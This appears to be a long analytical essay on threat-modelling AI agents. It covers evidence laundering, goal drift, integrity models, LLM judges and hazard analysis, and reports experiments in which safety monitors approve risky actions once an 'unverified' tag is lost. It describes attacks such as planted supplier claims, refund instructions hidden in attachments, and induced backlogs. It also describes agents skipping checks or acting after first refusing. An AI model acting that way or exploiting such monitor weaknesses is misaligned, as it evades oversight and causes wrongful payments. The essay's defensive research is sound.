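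The case study has a similar limitation. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz assessed a sandboxed chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customer emails. They did identify the untrusted emails as a critical entry point, which is also where the bank-account run begins. They then ran 50 adversarial prompts three times each, and the attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first and 15% after the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and enclosed the emails in markers. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot left its assigned scope, disclosed its system prompt or produced prohibited content, so repeating a supplier's false assertion probably wouldn't have counted. The study also didn't compare its approach with ordinary STRIDE, so the improvement supports the fixes but not the new categories.

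*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category includes prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool use and "reasoning subversion". The bank-account run would be context poisoning if the supplier's lie counts as the poison. The backlog run has no attacker, so it doesn't fit. Each of the original six categories corresponds to a property that an analyst can check, such as authentication, while A groups different problems by the type of system that has them.

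ASTRIDE automates the analysis by having three image-reading models each examine a system diagram and a fourth model merge their findings. On a sample diagram, one of the image models at first found only prompt injection. After further training, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. Another learned to recommend hashing the agent's memory and tracking its provenance. Provenance tracking could help in the bank-account run, though hashing would not. Bandara and colleagues trained the models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams labelled with these threats, so the examples show that the models learned the labels. The evaluation does not count the threats the models missed or test whether the extra letter helps a human analyst.

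Of the extensions, STRIDE+LM appears to fit these failures best. Novack (2025), an employee of the vendor Aiceberg, presents it in *Agentic AI Security*, a guest post on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog. It adds "lack of accountability", for actions without a clear owner, and "misunderstanding", for undesirable assessments that a model makes because of malicious intervention or lack of context. A model can lack context even when there is no attacker. The payment step lacked the context that would have changed its decision, and the agent in the backlog run had arguably lost the context that explained why the supplier checks mattered.

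Novack mapped 25 of OWASP's threats to language models and agents, putting 18 in STRIDE's original six categories and seven in the two new ones. This supports the view that STRIDE already handles most of what can go wrong with agents. But Novack lists the threats closest to laundering and drift (cascading hallucinations, misaligned behaviour and "intent breaking") among those that need new kinds of control. Almost any mistake by a language model would fit the "Misunderstanding" category, so an analyst still has to work out which mistakes to look for and where.

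### An audit that started from STRIDE

ClawAudit is better evidence for the view, because its designers used STRIDE to decide where to look and then found real vulnerabilities. They drew a data-flow diagram of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, and marked three main trust boundaries: where user input enters, where the program's core hands work to tools, and where the agent contacts the network. At each boundary they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits between the two.

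They split tampering into two categories because untrusted text can do harm both where the program builds a prompt or writes to memory and where it runs a tool. A rule that catches one kind of bug would miss the other. They left out denial of service as a category, but when such a bug was visible in the code itself, such as a missing size limit, they kept it and filed it under the nearest other category.

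The prompt-handling category points an analyst towards evidence laundering. It covers the components that build prompts and write to memory, and its test question is whether a text is safe to place among trusted instructions. An analyst who asked this about the summary in the bank-account run would have to find out where "approved by finance" came from.

The researchers turned the five categories into search rules for two code-scanning tools, Semgrep and CodeQL. They wrote the rules from 229 published OpenClaw vulnerabilities and tested them on 217 later ones. With the new rules, Semgrep detected 67% of the later vulnerabilities, up from 22%, and CodeQL detected 75%, up from 14%. These figures are generous because any warning in a file that the eventual fix changed counted as a detection. When the researchers scanned the current version of OpenClaw and checked 25 warnings from each tool,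 only three from each were correct. Past vulnerabilities shaped the rules as much as STRIDE did, so the results can't show how much STRIDE contributed by itself.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* also excludes failures that depend on the model's semantic judgment, and a summariser dropping a caveat is one of these. Only three of the 44 Semgrep rules in the five categories concern prompt handling. The tools did worst on bugs that depend on what somebody intended, such as a list of forbidden inputs with an entry missing, which looks correct to anyone who doesn't know what should be on it. Even with the new rules, the tools found only 38% and 50% of such bugs. The words "approved by finance" pose the same difficulty, because a reader can't see anything wrong with them without knowing who made the claim. STRIDE can therefore lead an analyst to the summariser, but the analyst still needs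 a way to recognise the fault there.

### Integrity before STRIDE

STRIDE defines tampering as a violation of integrity. Kenneth Biba had given integrity a broader meaning two decades earlier in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. Under his definition, a system has integrity if others can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one.

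MITRE's report, written almost fifty years ago, distinguishes direct threats, such as writing to a protected database, from indirect ones, in which one part of a system relies on bad data or programs from another. According to the report, guarding against an indirect threat requires knowing, each time a program uses a piece of information, where it originally came from and how it got there. The payment step failed to meet this requirement.

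Biba's remedy was to give every program and every piece of data an integrity level. He proposed three policies, which differ in what happens when a program reads data below its own level:

- Strict integrity forbids it. A program also can't write to data above its level. This is the policy people usually mean by "the Biba model", according to Young, in *Foundations of Computer Security*.
- The ring policy allows it and leaves the program's level unchanged.
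- The low-water mark policy allows it but lowers the program's level to match. If i(s) is the level of program s and i(o) the level of data o, then after the reading i(s) becomes min(i(s), i(o)).

Strict integrity would make the purchasing agent useless, because an agent with authority to pay could not read a supplier's email. The choice between the other two policies depends on how far the designer trusts the program. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that a program processes its inputs correctly, whereas the low-water mark policy assumes only that the program introduces no low-integrity information of its own. An agent system that keeps no labels in effect follows the ring policy. Its summariser may read anything, and the agent trusts whatever the summariser writes as much as its own notes. The summariser in the bank-account run did not meet the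 ring policy's assumption. A hallucinated approval would also break the low-water mark policy's weaker assumption.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson published an integrity model for businesses that, unlike Biba's, deals with mistakes as well as attacks. It separates "constrained" data, which the system must keep valid, from "unconstrained" data, which arrives from outside. Only certified programs may change constrained data. A certified program that accepts unconstrained data must either convert it into a valid constrained item or reject it, and the certifier has to be satisfied that the program will do so for every possible input. In the purchasing system, the supplier's email is unconstrained, while a finance approval should be constrained. The summariser turned the email into an approval without being certified to do so. It is hard to see how anyone could certify it, because they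 would have to vouch for how a language model treats every email a supplier might send.

Security engineers have also long known that a system can fail even when every component works. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare had given its compiler permission to write to the directory where the compiler was stored, so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

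Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries the right to write to it, so a user who has no right to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

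In the purchasing system, the finance department could issue a capability to pay one particular account. The supplier could not write one in an email, and the summariser could not create one by shortening a sentence. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post on the security company Semgrep's blog, recommends capabilities for AI agents on the expectation that agents will create many more confused deputies. The comparison isn't exact, because Hardy's compiler used the wrong authority, while the payment step used the right authority on bad grounds. In both cases, however, information loses integrity as it moves through a system. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks and relates this to the standard definition of integrity of information flow.

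### Laundering as endorsement without a check

Information-flow control extends the idea of integrity levels by attaching labels to data and tracking them through a program. A program can sometimes justifiably raise a label, for example after validating a form that a stranger filled in. Researchers call this endorsement. A well-designed system endorses data only at known points and after a suitable check. Evidence laundering is endorsement without the check, in which a claim enters a component with a low label and leaves with a high one.

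The bank-account run ends differently if the harness labels information from outside the company as low integrity and information from the company's own staff as high integrity. The harness stores each label separately from the text, so the summariser cannot delete it, and gives every new text the lowest label among its inputs.

1. The supplier's email arrives with the label low.
2. The agent writes its notes from the email (low) and the company's instruction (high). The notes get min(low, high), which is low.
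3. The summariser shortens the notes and drops "according to the supplier". The wording has changed, but the summary is still low.
4. The payment step requires a high label on any approval of a changed account. The summary's label is low, so the harness blocks the payment and asks the finance department.
5. A member of the finance department looks into the request. If it is genuine, that person enters an approval labelled high, and the payment goes ahead.

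The last step is a proper endorsement because someone authorised to approve the account has checked it. The scheme would rightly block the payment at first even if the supplier's claim were true. It also doesn't matter whether the summariser dropped the caveat by accident or because an attacker made it do so.

The same rule deals with semantic laundering, in which a program stores a second model's opinion as an observation, because the opinion would inherit the low label of the material the second model read. The rule doesn't help with the case Li and Xia describe, where a compromised system signs a false record. The record would enter with a high label and keep it.

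Labels also let the analyst ask whether each process in the diagram can give its output a higher label than its lowest input and, if so, what check justifies the increase. The purchasing agent's summariser can do this, and no check justifies it. An analyst can ask this question under tampering without adding a seventh category to STRIDE, and it is more specific than anything in STRIDE-AI, ASTRIDE or STRIDE+LM. But the question comes from integrity theory, and an analyst who had learned only STRIDE's six categories would have no particular reason to think of it. The claim that existing concepts cover evidence laundering is therefore much more convincing for computer security as a whole than for STRIDE.

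### What labels cannot do

Labels don't stop the backlog run. Suppose all the invoices come from the company's own accounts system and are labelled high, as are the company's instruction and the agent's notes. The minimum of these labels is then high at every step, so the harness lets the payments through. Because labels only show where information came from, they can't show whether the agent is still giving proper weight to everything it was told to do.

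Biba's definition of integrity covers the goal drift in the backlog run, since the agent no longer keeps to its code of behaviour. However, MITRE treats a fault inside a subsystem as an internal threat, more likely to come from error than from malice, and leaves it to program verification. An expert establishes at the start that the program behaves properly, and the integrity policy then protects it from outside interference. Nobody can yet verify a language model's behaviour over a long run in this way.

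The Clark–Wilson model does more to protect the money. The company could write the supplier check into the payment program, which would then block payments to any changed account without a record from finance. Even if the agent forgot the check, no wrong payment would follow. But this protects only the duties that somebody has written into a program. If the company had also asked the agent to query unusual orders, a drifting agent might stop doing so, and no program would detect it. Companies often use agents for duties like this because they are hard to write as rules.

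Labels have a further problem even with evidence laundering, because low labels spread. Under the low-water mark policy, a single email from a supplier lowers the agent's level, and everything the agent writes afterwards is low, so everything drifts towards the lowest level. Designers of military systems had the opposite trouble with secrecy labels. Under one early policy, a dictionary became secret once somebody consulted it while writing a secret report, and over time everything drifted towards the highest classification.

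This is worse in an agent than in ordinary software. A programmer can often work out which inputs affect a given output of a conventional program, but a language model reads its whole context, so a cautious harness must treat every sentence the model writes as dependent on everything it has read. After a morning of supplier emails, hardly anything the purchasing agent had written would still be labelled high, and the harness would block legitimate payments along with fraudulent ones.

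Designers can slow the spread, for example by having a separate model read each email and return only a few fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount. Tests of information-flow tracking in agents have begun to measure how much such restrictions reduce agents' usefulness. Designers can also have people endorse the blocked items by hand, but a finance clerk who receives several hundred such requests a day may well start approving them unread, which would again be endorsement without a check.

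## The view that these are design and reliability faults rather than threats

Both sides of the argument so far treat evidence laundering and goal drift as matters for a security review, but disagree about which concepts the reviewer needs. Other writers think a security review is the wrong place to start, because both failures would happen even if nobody attacked the agent. In their view, an agent launders evidence because of how engineers designed it, and drifts because it reasons badly over a long run.

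Oleg Romanchuk and Roman Bondar make the most developed case for treating laundering as a design and reliability fault in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (January 2026). They trace semantic laundering to how an agent program tracks which claims are justified.

### Warrant and laundering

Romanchuk and Bondar take the term "warrant" from the philosophy of knowledge. They define the warrant of a proposition P as a pair:

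warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

O is the set of observations that support P, and I is the set of inference rules that lead from those observations to P. One warrant is stronger than another if it contains all of the other's observations and rules, plus at least one more. Many pairs of claims cannot be ranked because each rests on an observation or rule that the other lacks.

A step by an agent strengthens a claim's warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule. A rule is validated if someone has independently established that it is correct, as with a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. A language model's output does not count as a validated rule, however persuasive it is. In the bank-account run, the only observation supporting "finance has approved the account" is the supplier's statement in an email. The agent could strengthen the claim by finding a record of the approval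 from the finance department, but not by summarizing the email more clearly.

A boundary B, which may be a tool call, an interface or a model, launders a proposition when four conditions hold:

1. A proposition P₁ has weak warrant.
2. P₁ passes through B.
3. The result, P₂ = B(P₁), has strong warrant.
4. No step between P₁ and P₂ added an observation or a validated rule.

Taken literally, these conditions contradict each other. If warrant consists of observations and rules, and nothing has added to either, P₂ cannot have a stronger warrant than P₁. The definition makes sense if "strong" in the third condition refers to the standing that the system gives P₂, regardless of how well P₂ is actually supported.

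Romanchuk and Bondar explain laundering with the Warrant Erosion Principle. Under this principle, any process that interprets or generates text may break the link between a claim and the facts that would make the claim true. They argue that assuming the link has survived is unjustified unless the system's design guarantees it, but they don't claim that interpretation always destroys knowledge.

The link can also break when the claim happens to be true, so that the system is right, but for a reason unrelated to the facts. Philosophers call this a Gettier case, after a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier on justified true beliefs that don't seem to amount to knowledge. Gettier's cases depend on luck, but Romanchuk and Bondar argue that the usual design of agents produces such cases systematically.

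### The self-licensing theorem

Their main result, the Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing, states that agents of the usual design cannot avoid circular justification. It rests on three assumptions about the program that runs the agent:

1. The program treats the agent's outputs and the tools' outputs as interchangeable propositions of one type.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
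3. It gives each proposition a status (assert it, assert it conditionally or refuse), and text from a language model can influence that status.

The proof has six steps. Suppose the purchasing agent can call a "risk expert" tool, which is a second language model:

1. The agent generates a claim, p₁, that the new account is safe to pay.
2. The agent calls the tool, which passes p₁ to the second model and returns its answer, p₂, that the account is indeed safe.
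3. By the second assumption, the program stores p₂ as an observation.
4. By the third assumption, p₂ helps to determine the status of p₁.
5. Since p₁ and p₂ are of the same type, a proposition of that type has helped to set the status of another.
6. The status of p₁ therefore depends partly on the same kind of process that produced p₁, which Romanchuk and Bondar call circular.

They propose to prevent this by having the program record a class for every tool:

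- An OBSERVER reads the state of the world, like a sensor or a database query. Its results may count as observations.
- A COMPUTATION transforms existing observations in a fixed way, for example by sorting them. Its results may also count.
- A GENERATOR produces new propositions. Every language model belongs here, and its results may not count as observations.

According to Romanchuk and Bondar, common agent programs don't record these classes.

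They conclude that better models cannot solve the problem, because even an ideal language model would produce propositions, not observations. They apply the same reasoning to LLM judges (language models that assess another model's output) and call such evaluation structurally unsound unless the program distinguishes the classes. They offer no experiments, arguing that the theorem follows from its assumptions.

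### What a second model's approval is worth

The proof shows that p₂ influences the status of p₁, but not that p₂ is worthless as evidence for p₁. Two accountants who check each other's sums also produce the same type of output by the same kind of process, but they still catch each other's mistakes.

Suppose the agent's claims are right with probability 0.7, and a reviewing model approves 90% of right claims and 30% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule:

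P(right | approved) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875

The approval has raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.875. Suppose instead that whatever misleads the agent usually misleads the reviewer too, so the reviewer approves 90% of wrong claims as well as 90% of correct ones. The probability after approval is then 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.7, the same as before it.

| Reviewer | Approves right claims | Approves wrong claims | Chance the claim is right after approval | Chance the claim is right after rejection |
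|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes mostly its own errors | 90% | 30% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Shares the agent's errors | 90% | 90% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The reviewers differ in how independent their errors are of the agent's. Their class cannot explain the difference, because both are GENERATORs. Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that a higher probability is not a stronger warrant, since the reviewer has observed nothing new. But a company deciding whether to pay would want to know the probability. Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of a validated rule may also include such a reviewer if someone has measured its error rates against known answers, since trusting its approval as far as those rates justify is rather like trusting a tested thermometer.

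Experiments suggest that model reviewers can be informative. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) used language models as judges to find errors in model-written plans for physical tasks. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, was right 98–100% of the time when it flagged an error, though it generally found only 62–68% of the errors. Judges mostly did best on plans from their own model, the opposite of what one would expect if shared errors were the main problem.

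Other studies find that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect for judges that choose the better of two answers. Their main group had ten judges, made from five openly available models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.206, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. For n judges, the equivalent number of independent ones is

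n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their remaining errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using different providers barely helped, since errors were about as correlated between strong models from different companies as between those from one company. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones helped more, raising the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of that mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote of the three strong models (93.3%).

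A different kind of reviewer may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with specialised decision models and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model. These studies mainly measure errors that judges share with each other, whereas the calculation above depends on errors that a reviewer shares with the agent. Similar training could plausibly cause both.

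A reviewer's error rates can also change when the agent changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared the verdicts of unchanged LLM judges with test results for software patches from 35 submissions to a coding benchmark. The judges wrongly accepted failed patches more often when the agent was more capable. When Li corrected the verdicts on a new version of an agent using error rates measured on the old version, the error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The 30% in the calculation above might therefore be accurate for the present purchasing agent but too low for its replacement.

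The theorem is therefore wrong as a general claim about model reviewers, but it is a useful warning about programs that give full credit to any approval. Such a program treats the two reviewers in the table alike, even though one's approval is worth nothing.

### What the tool classes miss

The three tool classes don't always show whether a result is good evidence. A database query returns whatever somebody has stored, although Romanchuk and Bondar say that it returns the actual state of the external world. If the purchasing agent writes "approved by finance" into the supplier register, a later query will retrieve those words through an OBSERVER, and the claim will count as an observation. ATFAA's belief loops, in which an agent retrieves its own earlier conclusion as evidence, work the same way.

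The email tool is an OBSERVER, and it correctly observes that the supplier sent a message. But a program that labels the tool's whole output as an observation could also store finance's approval as one, even though the tool observed only the supplier's claim. The label needs to apply to the statement "the supplier says finance has approved", and a summariser can shorten that to "finance has approved".

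Conversely, a GENERATOR may supply a new observation, which is one of the two things that can strengthen a warrant. Suppose the agent calls a model that can read the finance department's mailbox, and the model reports that the finance director approved the account on Tuesday. The report may carry a new observation because the model has read a document the agent hasn't seen. Under the proposed rule, the report still stays weak because a model wrote it. A better design would have the tool return the director's message along with the report, so that the program could check the report against the message.

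Romanchuk and Bondar call their rule "content-based", in contrast to rules that trust a claim because of the channel it arrived through. But their sample code checks the tool's class and whether the result is confirmed, not the claim's content. It also rates every COMPUTATION result as weak, although the paper's text allows such results to count as observations. The classes are most useful during design, because they prompt an engineer to ask whether a tool has observed anything. They would also lead the engineer to the summariser in the bank-account run, a GENERATOR whose output the payment step treats as fact.

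### Goal drift as a fault in reasoning

Several writers take a similar view of goal drift, though they disagree about what kind of fault it is. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call goal drift and specification gaming reasoning failures rather than attacks. They describe drift as an agent reinterpreting its goal slightly at each step until it is pursuing something else. Their chapter also lists drift among six "threat categories", so they evidently use "threat" for anything that might go wrong. In that sense of the word, a reasoning failure can still belong in a threat model.

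Their best argument for treating drift separately is a calculation about agents that pass a task along a chain. They assume an 8% chance at each handoff that the next agent will ask for more authority than the previous one had. If nothing stops these requests, the chance that the final action exceeds the original authority is 1 − 0.92⁸, or 48.7%, after eight handoffs. If the system refuses 95% of the excessive requests at each handoff and, at the final tool call, 90% of those that remain, the chance falls to 0.32%. Goal drift accumulates separately, reaching 34% after eight handoffs in their example, or about 5% per handoff. The authority checks don't reduce this figure, because an agent can drift without asking for new permission.

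These percentages are illustrative, so the calculation is not evidence of how common drift is. But the reasoning applies to the backlog run, where the agent had permission to make every payment. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend comparing what the agent achieves with what its owner intended, which in the purchasing system would mean looking at supplier checks as well as closed invoices.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed et al., 2026) lists "value drift over extended operation" as an alignment failure, alongside goals mislearned in training. This classification suggests changing how developers train the model, but Syed and colleagues find little evidence that current training methods would be enough. For example, process reward models score each step of a model's reasoning, and most of the evidence for them comes from mathematics, where a step is often clearly right or wrong. In the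 backlog run, by contrast, each payment might look reasonable by itself.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats drift mainly as a performance problem that occurs when a temporary subgoal dominates the overall task. An agent answering a question that needs several pieces of evidence might keep searching for one of them, wasting effort and perhaps never answering. In a system with several agents, one agent may put its own role ahead of the shared task. This account fits the backlog run well, since clearing invoices was a legitimate part of the job. But the harm in that run was a payment made without a proper check, and a measure of efficiency could improve as the agent skipped more checks.

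*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) places the fault in the agent loop. It uses "safety drift" to describe an agent that first refuses an unsafe action or urges caution, but later carries out the action. The researchers replayed their logs of such failures and found that simple fixed rules could have caught every one before the action took place. They conclude that many of these failures persist because nothing enforces the constraints, rather than because the models lack ability. The replay covered only failures already recorded, so it is weaker evidence about new ones.

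These explanations can all be true of the same run. The backlog agent may have reasoned badly because of its training, in a loop that had no independent check on payments. Some apparent drift may also come from how people measure it. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that if an LLM judge interprets its criteria inconsistently, the agent will seem to have drifted even if its behaviour is the same. Li found that judges' errors depend on the agent, which creates a similar problem when a company replaces one version of an agent with another.

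### Which team owns the problem

The label affects who has to deal with the failure. A security team usually asks what an attacker could gain, so it might close a report about the backlog run because no attacker was involved. A quality team would probably measure how often the agent completes its work correctly. By that measure, one wrong payment in several thousand could look acceptable, even if it was very large. A safety team would be more likely to consider the harm first, but many companies that use purchasing agents have no such team for software.

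*AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, warns that people often blame the model for failures that have other causes. A failed task may result from weak control over tools, a missing approval step or poor logging. If the company had reported the backlog run to the model's developer as a reasoning fault, it might have waited for a better model instead of putting a check in front of the payment tool.

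Darapaneni and colleagues divide the work by stage:

| Stage | Owner |
|---|---|
| Registering the agent | Platform and security |
| Testing before deployment | Governance body |
| Controls while the agent runs | Automated controls and on-call staff |
| Auditing afterwards | Audit and ethics function |
| Improvement | Several functions together |

Under this scheme, goal drift would most naturally be found in the audit, which covers the quality of outcomes. Audits happen weekly to quarterly, depending on the risk, and the backlog agent could have paid hundreds of invoices before the next one. Someone would also have to make the runtime controls sensitive to drift, and the table doesn't assign that job to anyone in particular.

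Naming an owner may not be enough if agents make more decisions than people can check. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes organisations in which decisions follow the correct procedures, but nobody both authorises a decision and understands it. It argues that better tools can only postpone this. An organisation would have to limit the number of decisions, make someone responsible for whole groups of them, or accept that the system acts autonomously and take on the liability. Limiting the number of decisions would mean that the purchasing company paid invoices more slowly, which would defeat part of the agent's purpose.

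### Hazard analysis made for accidents

If these failures are more like accidents than attacks, methods from safety engineering may suit them better than STRIDE. Of these methods, researchers have applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) most directly to agents. Engineers use STPA in aviation and other high-risk industries, and it belongs to a wider approach to accidents called STAMP, associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA deals with accidents in which every component works as designed. Every component also worked as designed in the bank-account run.

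An analyst using STPA on the purchasing agent would go through four stages:

1. Identify the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is money paid to the wrong party, and the hazard is that the system can pay into an account finance has not confirmed.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback they receive. The company instructs the agent, the agent commands the payment tool, and finance reports to the agent.
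3. Find the unsafe control actions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applied STPA to a system whose language models call other software, asks whether each command could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Paying before finance has confirmed the account is out of sequence, and never asking finance is an absent command.
4. Work out why these might happen. The agent might believe that finance has confirmed the account because a summary lost its attribution. It might also fail to ask because it has come to treat clearing invoices as its goal.

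The third stage of STPA covers both runs without mentioning an attacker, which is an advantage over the STRIDE analysis of the same system. The fourth stage is harder. It makes the analyst ask why the agent might believe something false, but to answer that, the analyst still has to know that summarisers drop attributions.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA for a calendar agent. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails colleagues and reveals the reason. Nobody attacks the agent, and the calendar and email tools do what the agent asks.

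Doshi and colleagues listed the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then derived possible losses from these values and requirements from the losses. For example, emails must not include private details without the user's permission, and the agent must tell all attendees when a meeting changes. They rewrote the requirements as rules that a separate program could enforce on tool calls. For the purchasing agent, this method would probably lead to the same check in front of the payment tool as the Clark–Wilson model.

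So far the idea has been tested only in a formal model. When the model left out the rules, the checking software quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data. With the rules included, it found no leak within the limits of its search, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result depends on the model's labels for what is private, and a real system would need a source for those labels.

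Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an AI company. They decided against some older methods, including fault trees, which trace an accident back to individual parts that failed and assume a clear triggering event. The backlog run has neither a failed part nor a clear trigger.

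One method Carlucci and colleagues used, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how small variations in everyday work can add up to a hazard. They used it to study how safeguards might weaken gradually. This resembles goal drift, but it affects the organisation around the agent, not the agent's goal. They worked from public documents about a generic company and say that other analysts would probably reach different results.

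Researchers have therefore applied hazard analysis to agents, but mostly in small or hypothetical cases. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains STAMP to people who work on responsible AI, but leaves open whether the approach will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere.

### Attackers can use faults that nobody planted

Security specialists have good reason to reject the view that these are only design faults. Most software vulnerabilities are also design or programming mistakes, and they become security problems because an attacker can use them. The compiler at Tymshare, for example, overwrote the billing records because of an ordinary decision about permissions. Even if the summariser in the bank-account run drops attributions by accident, a dishonest supplier who notices can write emails that exploit this.

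Darapaneni and colleagues give an example in which an attacker exploits the same weakness. A government office uses a chain of agents to handle public complaints, and someone attaches a document containing an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. One agent summarises the document, and the next receives the instruction as part of the summary, with no sign that it came from an attachment rather than the official in charge. The missing provenance is a design fault, and it would also cause trouble if the attachment contained an honest mistake.

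An error rate is also more dangerous when an attacker can exploit it. The reviewer in the calculation above approves 30% of wrong claims, which might be tolerable if wrong claims were rare accidents. But a dishonest supplier could send ten differently worded claims, and if the reviewer judged each independently, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Doshi and colleagues note more generally that a persistent attacker may need only one success. A quality team that measured the average error rate on normal invoices would miss this risk.

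Attackers may also be able to encourage goal drift. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) classifies gradual departure from instructions as a governance problem, but says it is especially likely in adversarial conditions. A supplier could send the purchasing agent hundreds of small, genuine invoices to create a backlog, wait until the agent began to skip checks, and then announce a new bank account. Every message before the last would be honest, and no message would contain an instruction to the agent.

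This reply doesn't make every case an attack, since nobody exploited anything in the original backlog run. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agent failures, records the source of a risk separately from the way the agent fails, so its users don't have to classify a case as either a fault or an attack. One of its failure modes is trusting a tool's output without validating it. A company that kept its records this way could enter the bank-account run under that failure mode whether the supplier had lied or made an honest mistake. The security and quality teams could then both work from the same entry.

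## How often evidence loses its caveats, with and without an attacker

Most of the cases so far, including the bank-account run, have been hypothetical. Experiments from 2026 measure how often a caveat disappears when a model rewrites a claim, what the next component does without the caveat, and what an attacker can add. The researchers built their own test cases, so the rates below describe those cases and not agents in everyday use.

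### What a safety monitor does without the caveat

Hu first tested the end of the chain, where a safety monitor reads a short note about an action and approves or refuses it. Hu wrote 56 actions for the test. Forty are risky actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as approving a $9,800 vendor invoice that has no matching purchase order. The other 16 are routine jobs that a monitor should approve, such as restarting a test server that is returning errors. Hu left out plainly harmful actions because a capable monitor would refuse them regardless of the note.

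Each monitor saw every action with four versions of the note:

- **No claim:** the note requests the action and doesn't mention authorisation.
- **Marker visible:** the note adds that a planning agent asserts that the action is authorised, and tags this assertion as unverified.
- **Marker lost:** the note states only that the action is authorised.
- **Explicitly verified:** the note states that the action is authorised and tags this as verified.

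If p is a monitor's average approval rate for the risky actions, Hu's main measure, the status-loss effect, is

Δ(status) = p(marker lost) − p(marker visible)

Hu also calculates p(marker lost) − p(no claim), which shows how much an unsupported claim raises p compared with no claim, and p(verified) − p(marker lost), which shows whether the monitor treats a checked claim differently from an unsupported one.

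Eleven models served as monitors. Nine were open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For these, Hu recorded the probability each model assigned to approving. For the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, Hu counted approvals over five sampled answers.

| Monitor | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Verified | Status-loss effect (points) |
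|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% | 55 |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% | 23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 11 |
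| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% | 93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% | 52 |

When the caveat disappeared, Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky actions instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% instead of 9%. Without the caveat, most monitors approved a bare claim about as often as a verified one.

Six of the eleven monitors mostly approved risky actions even when the claim of authorisation was marked as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of these actions when nobody claimed authorisation, and 99% when the note contained a claim explicitly tagged as unverified. Losing the caveat did little further harm in these six monitors because it had little effect on their decisions to begin with.

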